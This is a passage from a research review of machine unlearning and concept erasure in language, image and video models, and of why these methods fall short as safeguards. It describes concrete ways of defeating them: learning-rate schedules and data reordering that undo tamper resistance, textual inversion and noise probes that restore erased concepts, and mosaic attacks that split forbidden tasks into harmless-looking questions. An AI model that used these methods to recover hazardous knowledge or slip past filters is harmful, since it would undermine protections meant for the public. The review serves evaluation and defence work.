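Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks had failed. The first few training steps on the TAR model produced enormous updates that damaged the model, so it could no longer learn well. An attacker can avoid this by starting with a very low learning rate. One of the original attacks raised the rate gradually over 30 steps and then held it constant. When they raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it again, the attack succeeded much more consistently. A widely used training program also worked better than the one written for the original tests. None of these changes requires special skill, and attackers would probably try them as soon as training became unstable.

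Two further tests showed that the knowledge was still in the weights. Training on the retain set, which should have contained nothing the model had unlearned, largely restored the biology score. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from its free text, the first published TAR model got over 45 per cent right without any retraining. The second published version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

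RepNoise is meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring harmful answers, but changing the order of the fine-tuning data was enough to defeat it at two of the three learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

In the final version of the TAR paper, dated February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues cite the re-test and claim resistance to "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" instead of thousands, though the main text gives no reason for the reduction. They acknowledge that the defence is weaker against some learning rates and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. They expect that later work could easily fix these weaknesses, and they show that they can patch particular ones. That may be true of each attack they know about, but patching one attack at a time doesn't answer the objection that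 the next change of settings may work too.

Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are useless. They compare them with safes that carry a TL-15 rating, which certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model, provided the claim specifies the attacker's tools and time.

No one seems to have published a comparable re-test yet of GRAM or of the 2026 method by Xiao and colleagues that did so well against relearning on cybersecurity. Both sets of results come from the teams that designed the methods, as TAR's original results did, and deserve the same caution until someone else has tried to break the models.

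### Attack budgets behind the word "robust"

The TAR results also depend on how much training the attacker gets. In the tests by Che and colleagues, tampering brought a TAR model to only 36 per cent, but their attacks stopped after 16 steps, while Qi and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000. The two groups may have tested different copies of the model, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference in results. Other studies vary just as widely.

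| Study | Attacker's training budget |
|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 5 to 1,000 examples |
| Che and colleagues | Up to 16 steps and 128 examples |
| Lee and colleagues, language and arithmetic | 500 steps at several learning rates |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 steps by default, in 26 set-ups |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | 1,000 steps of 32 or 64 examples |
| O’Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps of 16 examples |

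The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's size because the number of examples per step can vary. The attack on the filtered models took ten times as many steps as the longest runs by Qi and colleagues but processed only two and a half times as many examples (160,000 versus 64,000). Token totals can also include repeated data. O'Brien and colleagues went through their data twice, so the 300 million tokens their models saw included perhaps 150 million different ones.

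A method that survives 16 steps may still be useful when a customer fine-tunes on harmless data and unintentionally restores a little of the unlearned material. It offers almost no protection against someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person can keep training. Tamirisa and colleagues sensibly exclude attackers who can spend a large share of the original training cost, because such people could train a model of their own. But that limit is far above 500 steps, since even the 10,000-step attack used only about a two-thousandth as many tokens as pretraining.

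### Hazards discovered after training

Filtering comes closest to true removal, but developers have to decide what to leave out before they train. Suppose researchers discover, a year after a model's release, that a harmless-looking branch of chemistry makes a poison much easier to produce. A filter aimed at virology will have left that chemistry in the model, and correcting the filter means training a new model. GRAM has the same limitation, because developers must choose in advance which subjects get separate neurons.

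Filtering can miss even a hazard known in advance. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) object that labelling harmful text is expensive at scale, and that larger models learn more from each example, so a few mislabelled documents could be enough to teach a dangerous ability. The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues largely answers the objection about expense, as it added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training. However, it was cheap partly because WMDP's forget set supplied its list of key terms, and a new hazard would first require collecting such a set. The objection about larger models remains open, because a filter that lets through too little harmful text to matter in a model of 6.9 billion parameters may let through too much for one a hundred times larger.

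When a hazard is discovered late, unlearning followed by distillation seems the most likely of the methods here to approach a filtered model. It would be a drastic repair for a very large model, at 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of retraining. It makes more sense when the developer already planned to distil the model into a smaller, cheaper version, since unlearning it first adds little to the cost. The large original would keep its knowledge, so it would have to stay private. Neither method can change weights that people have already downloaded.

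The objection therefore limits when developers can use filtering, but a filtered model is still useful as a standard for judging unlearning done after training. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone with a new unlearning method can apply it to the unfiltered model, attack the result and the filtered model in the same way, and measure how much sooner the unlearned model regains the hazardous knowledge. For a hazard outside biology, a developer could train a similar pair of small models. This comparison would not establish how the method performs on the full-sized model, but if the small unlearned model recovers much faster than the filtered one, the developer has little reason to trust the method on a larger model.

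## Erased concepts in image generators

Stable Diffusion, the public text-to-image model used in most research on this subject, makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the software adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a compressed picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. If $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ and $c$ is the caption, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2 .$$

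To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. Layers called cross-attention bring the prompt into each step. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)] .$$

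This is called guidance. A larger $w$ makes the picture follow the text more closely, and 7.5 is a common setting.

Concept erasure changes the network so that a named style, object or kind of explicit image no longer appears. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a method known as ESD, which reverses the guidance. It retrains the network so that its prediction for a prompt such as "Van Gogh" becomes

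$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)],$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength. The prompt then steers the picture away from Van Gogh. UCE, another common method, needs no retraining. It calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the network treats a celebrity's name, for example, like the words "a person".

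Developers test erasure with a second model, a classifier, that decides whether a picture shows the concept, because pictures have no answer key like those used to test unlearning in language models. The classifier's mistakes affect the result. Inputs other than the erased word can also produce the picture. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) and other studies from 2023 and 2024 recovered erased concepts by altering the inputs.

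### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two things an erasure method might do. Guidance-based avoidance changes where the prompt steers the model, which can still draw the concept if something else leads it there. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely by any route. The prompt still steers towards the concept, but the model draws something close to it instead.

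They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects and three art styles, and then tried to recover the concepts in several ways:

- Textual inversion learns a new "word", a list of numbers that stands in for a word in the prompt, from 100 pictures of the concept.
- UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt that brings the concept back.
- In diffusion completion, the base model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the unlearned model finishes the picture.
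- The noise probe adds extra noise at every step, makes 24 pictures per prompt and keeps the one that best matches the concept's name.

The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. RECE repeats closed-form edits like UCE's, and STEREO trains against prompts that recover the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

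| Test | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | ESD-u | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
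| Noise probe | 21.9 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

All seven methods looked successful with ordinary prompts, but under textual inversion their results ranged from 0.6 to 71.2 per cent. The results for UCE and both versions of ESD were consistent with avoidance throughout, while gradient ascent came closest to removal. STEREO resisted both searches over the text input, but the concept returned in a fifth of pictures when the base model ran the first ten steps of generation.

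The methods that resisted best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these concepts in only about half of the pictures after gradient ascent or STEREO, compared with three quarters after UCE. As with language models, some of the apparent removal may therefore be general damage.

Lu and colleagues also covered the centre of each picture and had the unlearned model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, compared with 78 per cent for the base model. These figures are weak evidence because the covered square was only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it could often have recognised a church from the uncovered part.

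Sampling settings affect the results here, as they did for language models. The ordinary-prompt results came from a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise into the same picture. With a standard sampler that adds randomness at each step, Lu and colleagues report recognition rates of 17 per cent for UCE and 20 per cent for ESD-x. It is unclear whether these figures also come from the best of several pictures, which would inflate them. If they don't, a developer could miss most of the leakage by testing with the default sampler.

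### Probes that supply part of the picture

Textual inversion recovered the most, but it may also inject information. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes it as a way for users to add a concept to a model from a few reference images, so the learned word may have supplied some of what the classifier recognised. The 2023 study on circumventing erasure checked for this and found that textual inversion works significantly worse for concepts poorly represented in the training data. This suggests that most of the image comes from the model, though running the probe on a generator trained without the concept would be a more direct test.

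A probe that adjusts the starting noise can supply the whole picture itself, because the noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the prompt empty and search for starting noise from which the unlearned model will reproduce a given picture. They found that this kind of search could make even a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, reproduce the erased concept. They then added a penalty for paths from noise to picture that a normal diffusion process would be unlikely to follow. They report that the penalty suppressed these false recoveries, but that the search still recovered concepts from models treated with existing erasure methods. They tested twelve such methods.

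In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found activation patterns that the base model produces for a concept and added a few dozen of them to the unlearned model during image generation. This brought nudity back in 48 to 77 per cent of test pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6 per cent for random patterns of the same size. Objects also often returned, but most art styles and copyrighted characters did not. The detector found no recoveries of Monet's style with any of the six methods, but it recognised his style in only 47 per cent of the base model's own pictures, so it may have missed some.

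These rates are probably somewhat too high. For each concept and method, the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported whichever did better on the test pictures. They also acknowledge that the patterns carry information from the base model, and that some pictures counted as recoveries showed only textures or parts of the object.

### Concepts that return after harmless training

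Further training on unrelated pictures avoids most of the injection problem, because those pictures don't show the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether erased concepts come back after such training, which is the image counterpart of benign relearning. They call such a return "concept resurgence".

The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and three of them also to version 2.1. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten others. In the other tasks, they erased the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, or unsafe content such as violence and self-harm, and then trained the model on other material of the same general type. For four of the methods on version 1.4, the table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier found the erased concept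 before and after this training.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are strong evidence that the ESD model still held the erased faces, because portraits of ten people can't teach a model what a hundred others look like. The classifier is also unusually reliable here, with over 99 per cent accuracy on Stable Diffusion's pictures of celebrities. Resurgence can begin after only 20 training steps, as it did after the researchers erased ten celebrities with MACE.

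UCE was the most stable method in this study but did worst under textual inversion in the tests by Lu and colleagues, probably because it breaks the link between a name and a face but leaves the face in the network. Training on other people's names doesn't repair that link, but a newly learned word bypasses it. On unsafe content, UCE was stable mainly because it had erased so little.

Erased objects occasionally appeared unprompted. One retrained model drew an automobile, an erased concept, when prompted for an aeroplane. This happened on fewer than 1 per cent of 2,000 prompts, but a service that generates millions of pictures would produce many such errors.

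Suriyakumar and colleagues also argue mathematically that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps with the erased concept. For a simplified linear model, they show that the part of the training gradient that falls in the erased directions has size at least

$$2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma},$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between any direction of the new training and the erased directions. Because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap, it is zero if even one direction of the new training misses the erased ones entirely. The formula then guarantees nothing, even if other directions overlap a great deal. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for resurgence than the proof.

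Leaving a concept out of the training data doesn't guarantee safety either, because image models can still produce it by combining other things they have learned. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested removing pictures of children from training data, using "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for the abusive images. When the filter missed a small percentage of the pictures, certain prompting strategies produced the stand-in with only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed. Fine-tuning could reintroduce a concept even after perfect filtering. The study concludes that current filters of this kind give limited protection when the model's weights are private and none when they are public.

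### Newer image and video models

These results may not apply to current generators. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), most erasure methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.x and tested mainly on it. Newer models such as FLUX predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) excluded ESD from its FLUX tests for this reason. UCE suppressed most concepts on FLUX, but the classifier still detected some churches and petrol pumps.

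In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) adapted textual inversion to three video generators. The table shows the percentage of output in which a classifier detected nudity. T2VUnlearning changes the model's weights, whereas the negative prompt only specifies what to leave out.

| Video model | Base model | Negative prompt, before → after probe | T2VUnlearning, before → after probe |
|---|---|---|---|
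| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

Changing the weights worked much better than a negative prompt, but the probe still recovered some nudity from every model. Xie and colleagues argue that whatever the probe recovers must come from the model, since probing doesn't change the weights. This is too strong, because with the negative prompt on CogVideoX-5B, the rate of nudity after probing was higher than the base model's own rate. The learned words therefore pushed the model towards nudity as well as undoing the erasure.

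Erasure can also fail in video when a concept is missing from the first frames but appears later. Xie and colleagues found this in several of their tests, and *FADE* (2026) shows erased parachutes and dogs reappearing midway through clips made with two other methods. A test that samples only the opening frames, or averages over all frames, could miss this.

### What a low detection rate supports

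The 2023 paper that introduced ESD also set the pattern for testing the erasure of nudity. It generated 4,703 images from a fixed list of prompts called I2P and counted detections by NudeNet, a program that looks for body parts. Later papers mostly kept NudeNet but changed which detections count, so their nudity rates are not directly comparable. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed body part detected with a confidence above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) requires 0.6 and includes bare feet, armpits and bellies, while *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) requires 0.7 and counts only breasts, genitals and the anus.

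Counting all exposed body parts together can hide a failure. *ScaleErasure* (2026) studies a generator that doesn't use diffusion. In its I2P results, armpits, bellies and feet made up 711 of the base model's 1,042 detections. UCE lowered the total to 646, but detections of female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and those of genitals from 3 to 22.

NudeNet also raises many false alarms. *TEA* (2026) found that it flagged 67.9 per cent of a set of FLUX pictures, while LlavaGuard, a model that judges whether a whole picture is unsafe, flagged 11.5 per cent of the same set. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures made under attack, but a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. On 83 labelled pictures, that check flagged 15 of the 19 explicit ones and raised no false alarms.

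These errors matter most when the detection rate is low. If $\pi$ is the true share of explicit pictures, $s$ the share of them that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake, the share it flags is

$$p = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 pictures and the stricter check flags 10. On the labelled set, this check caught 15 of 19 explicit pictures ($s$ = 0.79) and flagged none of the 64 harmless ones ($f$ = 0), which suggests that about 13 of the 1,000 are explicit. But with only 64 harmless pictures tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A rate of just 1 per cent would account for all 10 flags even if none of the pictures were explicit. The developer would have to look at the 10 flagged pictures, which is easy, and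 at a sample of the others to estimate how many explicit ones the check missed.

Even if the check flags nothing, the true rate of explicit pictures could be about 0.4 per cent, after allowing for chance and for a classifier that catches 79 per cent of them. At that rate, a service that makes a million pictures a day from similar prompts could produce almost 4,000 explicit ones.

The developer could therefore claim that on this list, with this sampler and this classifier, the unlearned model produces explicit pictures less often than the base model, and give an upper limit for the rate. The limit wouldn't apply to prompts that users write to get around the erasure, and *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that fixed lists can overestimate robustness. It also wouldn't apply after a customer fine-tunes the model, even on harmless pictures. The detection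 rate alone wouldn't show that the model still works, because a picture can pass the detector without fitting its prompt, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

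## From missing knowledge to a safer system

Suppose a developer has removed the forget set so completely that the weights could be those of a retain-only model. This is generous. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed three families of methods and found none that achieves it. But people use a model as part of a system, which also includes the prompt, the filters around the model and any search engine or software it can run. For perfect removal to make that system safe, four more things have to be true:

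1. Nothing gives the model the missing knowledge while someone is using it.
2. The model can't work out the missing knowledge from what it kept.
3. The forget set contained everything the hazard depends on.
4. A model that fails a test of knowledge is less useful to someone trying to do harm.

### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

Language models can learn from the text in their prompt without any change to their weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this defeats unlearning as a way to control content, though not as a way to protect privacy. They call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". If $M$ is the base model, $\hat M$ the unlearned model and $\hat X$ a question about the removed topic, then a suitable prompt gives

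$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X).$$

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. A user then writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing stripes as well would prevent this, but the model would also lose its concept of a zebra. Similarly, even if a developer deleted every mention of the word "bomb", a user could still describe a substance with the right properties to a model that retains its knowledge of chemistry.

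Exact unlearning doesn't help, because at best it produces a model that was never trained on tigers, and a user can still describe a tiger to that model in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they accept that a description alone isn't enough for some tasks. But O'Brien and colleagues' results support their argument, since models trained on filtered data did well on biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

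Someone who can paste in a dangerous recipe already has the text but may not be able to follow it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has found a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere and needs a model to explain the difficult parts. The objection that the user already has the information is less convincing in this case than for a single fact, such as a phone number.

The objection also fails when the system finds the text itself, since a model with a search engine can retrieve a paper the user has never heard of. Some tools supply abilities as well as facts. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, models could previously give step-by-step instructions for protein design software, and they can increasingly run some design workflows themselves. Unlearning changes only the language model, so the design software works as well as before, and a test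 with the tools switched off would miss what the model can do with it.

### Knowledge the model can work out

A model may also recover a missing fact by reasoning. Let $K$ be what the weights still hold, $P$ what the prompt and the tools supply, and $\text{Cl}(K \cup P)$ everything the model can work out from the two together. A hazardous fact $h$ is out of reach only if

$$h \notin \text{Cl}(K \cup P).$$

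Unlearning removes $h$ from $K$, which is a much weaker condition. Bogen and colleagues note that one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that a model could rebuild a software exploit from basic programming concepts, or that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical could find another that starts from different materials. The paper does not demonstrate either possibility.

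How serious this is depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can infer a randomly chosen birth year from other people's birth years, and some results in biology are similarly hard to guess without doing the experiment. The filtered models evidently couldn't work out the missing facts, since they scored at chance on WMDP biology when they had to produce the answer's text, but a stronger model with time to reason may work out more of them. Cybersecurity looks harder to protect this way, because exploits follow from how software works and a model that can run code can test its guesses.

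### Whether the forget set covers the hazard

Developers can list some dangerous information, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but for most hazards they have to decide where the subject ends. They can draw the boundary so narrowly that hazardous information remains in documents they left out, or so widely that they also remove school chemistry.

The image generator CommonCanvas shows how drawing the boundary of a forget set too narrowly can fail. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. According to Bogen and colleagues, it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the training data included people's own photographs of him at places such as Disney World. A forget set made up of the studio's pictures would have missed those photographs.

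For this reason, Bogen and colleagues insist that removing data and suppressing outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other. They think most people in these policy debates care mainly about outputs. But even perfect suppression of dangerous outputs would let through answers that are dangerous only in the hands of particular users. In one of their examples, a user knows everything about making a toxic molecule except how to carry out a single reaction, and the model explains it as it would to any chemistry student. Adding that reaction to the forget set would withhold it from chemistry students too.

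This user might have found the reaction with an ordinary search engine, and Bogen and colleagues leave open whether the model's help would then count as substantial. The answer depends on how much more people can do with a model than without one, which a forget set can't show.

Barez and colleagues rank unlearning targets by how hard they are to trace to training data. Individual records are the easiest, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking, and finally abilities that arise from combining several harmless skills. They regard privacy as the most promising use of unlearning because it concerns identifiable records. For hazards, they suggest revising the forget set repeatedly as people discover new routes to the same harm. This is sensible, but the first forget set will probably be incomplete.

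### Quiz scores and laboratory work

A high score on WMDP doesn't show that a model helps anybody in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and an introduction to language models, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

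The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

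The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

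Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis added after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which is about the strongest claim these numbers support.

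Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. Even on written tests, however, novices got less from the models than they could have. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* cites virology test scores of 28 per cent for novices with models and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone.

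Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know what to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer. Another explanation is that laboratory work needs manual skills that text can't teach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats lack of skill as a more common barrier than lack of knowledge for untrained people. Participants in both groups of the larger trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

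A later analysis of the trial's records found that the models were part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, examined the step in which participants chose DNA fragments to assemble. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments, with the right ones among them. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent. Using the original count of 56 gives a rate of 21 per cent, which makes the manual work look like a bigger obstacle than it was. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

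For unlearning, the trial means that a fall in a quiz score can't stand in for a fall in harm. A person with an unlearned model still has the internet. Unless the unlearned model actively misleads its users, unlearning can therefore take away no more than the base model had added:

$$s_{\text{base}} - s_{\text{unlearned}} \;\le\; s_{\text{base}} - s_{\text{internet}},$$

where $s$ is the share of people who succeed. In the trial, the right-hand side was about −1.4 percentage points, too close to zero to measure. Had somebody unlearned those models and brought their WMDP scores down to chance, the participants might have done no worse.

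The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show that such knowledge is harmless or that removing it is pointless. A trained biologist is better able to spot errors and ask precise questions. If wrong advice held participants back, a model that gives correct advice could help them more, and unlearning could then make a larger difference. None of the models in the trial had undergone unlearning, so a direct test would need a third group of participants using an unlearned model. With success rates near 5 per cent, it would also need far more people.

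Success in the laboratory is itself only a proxy for harm. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from language models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement that isn't based on outbreak data, but it shows they didn't expect the risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

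### Unlearning as one safeguard among several

These gaps rule out the claim that unlearning alone makes a system safe, but few defenders of unlearning rely on that claim. Bogen et al. and Barez et al. both recommend treating unlearning as one tool among several. A company can combine it with refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitoring that closes suspicious accounts. Each safeguard slows an attacker and adds to the risk of discovery. Shankar et al. consider suppression enough to stop casual attempts to extract information through prompts, but not a systematic search. Many would-be attackers may never get beyond casual attempts.

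Other safeguards also appear insufficient on their own. In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. Unlearning could help where those safeguards fail, and filters can catch some of what unlearning can't prevent, such as a user pasting a hazardous document into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues likewise argue that even exact unlearning needs filters to keep removed knowledge from coming back.

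The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether the same attempts defeat all of them. Let $R$, $F$ and $U$ be the events that an attempt gets past refusal training, past the filter and past unlearning. The chance that it gets past all three is

$$P(R \cap F \cap U) = P(R)\; P(F \mid R)\; P(U \mid R, F).$$

Suppose each of the three safeguards stops 90 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If every attempt that gets past the refusals also gets past the other two safeguards, one in ten succeeds, and those two add no protection. Even if the failures are independent, the system isn't safe without a limit on retries, because an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring is valuable largely because it can stop the attacker long before they make that many attempts.

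### When safeguards fail together

Filters, refusals and unlearning can all fail together, most clearly when the weights are published or stolen. As Bogen and colleagues point out, whoever runs the model then decides whether to install filters, and can also train away the refusals and try to restore the unlearned knowledge.

Safeguards can also share a blind spot. If a developer uses the same documents to choose the filter's key terms, unlearn the hazard and write the test questions, a subject missing from those documents gets past both the filter and the unlearning, and the test doesn't reveal the gap. Using separate experts and sources for each task would make this less likely.

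An attacker can exploit the boundary between harmless and dangerous knowledge. In what Shumailov and colleagues call a mosaic attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that each look permissible. The questions trigger neither a refusal nor the filter, and the answers rely on knowledge that the developer deliberately kept. Monitoring whole conversations might still detect the pattern, but not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts.

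Unlearning may weaken other safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. By the same reasoning, a model that has lost its knowledge of virology may no longer recognise a virology question as one to refuse. A separate filter can catch such questions instead, but Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman needs information about what he looks like. A filter for hazardous biology likewise needs some of the knowledge that the developer removed from the main model, and the developer then has to protect the filter too. Shumailov and colleagues note that refusals can also leak information, because when a model declines to explain one chemical recipe among many, a malicious user learns which one is worth pursuing.

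A developer who relies on several safeguards therefore can't measure each one's failure rate separately and multiply the results. The relevant failure rate is that of the complete system when attackers try to get past all the safeguards at once.

### Costs to legitimate biology and security work

The people most likely to ask about viruses or software flaws are those who work on them for good reasons. A vaccine researcher would notice the damage RMU did to Zephyr-7B's answers on virology and safe biology long before RMU stopped an attacker. Barez and colleagues make the same point about detailed vulnerability information, which security staff need to do their jobs.

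Some of these drawbacks also reduce safety. A programming assistant that knows nothing about a type of attack may write code that is vulnerable to it, or miss the vulnerability when reviewing code. If unlearning prevents one attack but leaves a thousand programs with a flaw that the base model would have caught, the public may be worse off. The unlearned model would still do well on a test that measures only how much an attacker can extract.

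Some products have harmful uses that nobody can separate from the intended ones. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a generator that proposes molecules for new medicines, partly to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires. The generator can't determine on its own whether a molecule is safe to swallow, which is why laboratory experiments and clinical trials exist. Removing whatever could help someone design a poison would probably make the generator much less useful.

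The damage can also build up. Barez and colleagues point out that when unlearning requests arrive one after another, each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded. If each round reduced performance by 1 per cent, 20 rounds would leave $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent, of the original performance. This is a particular problem for developers who follow the advice to keep revising the forget set as new hazards appear, because every revision adds another round.

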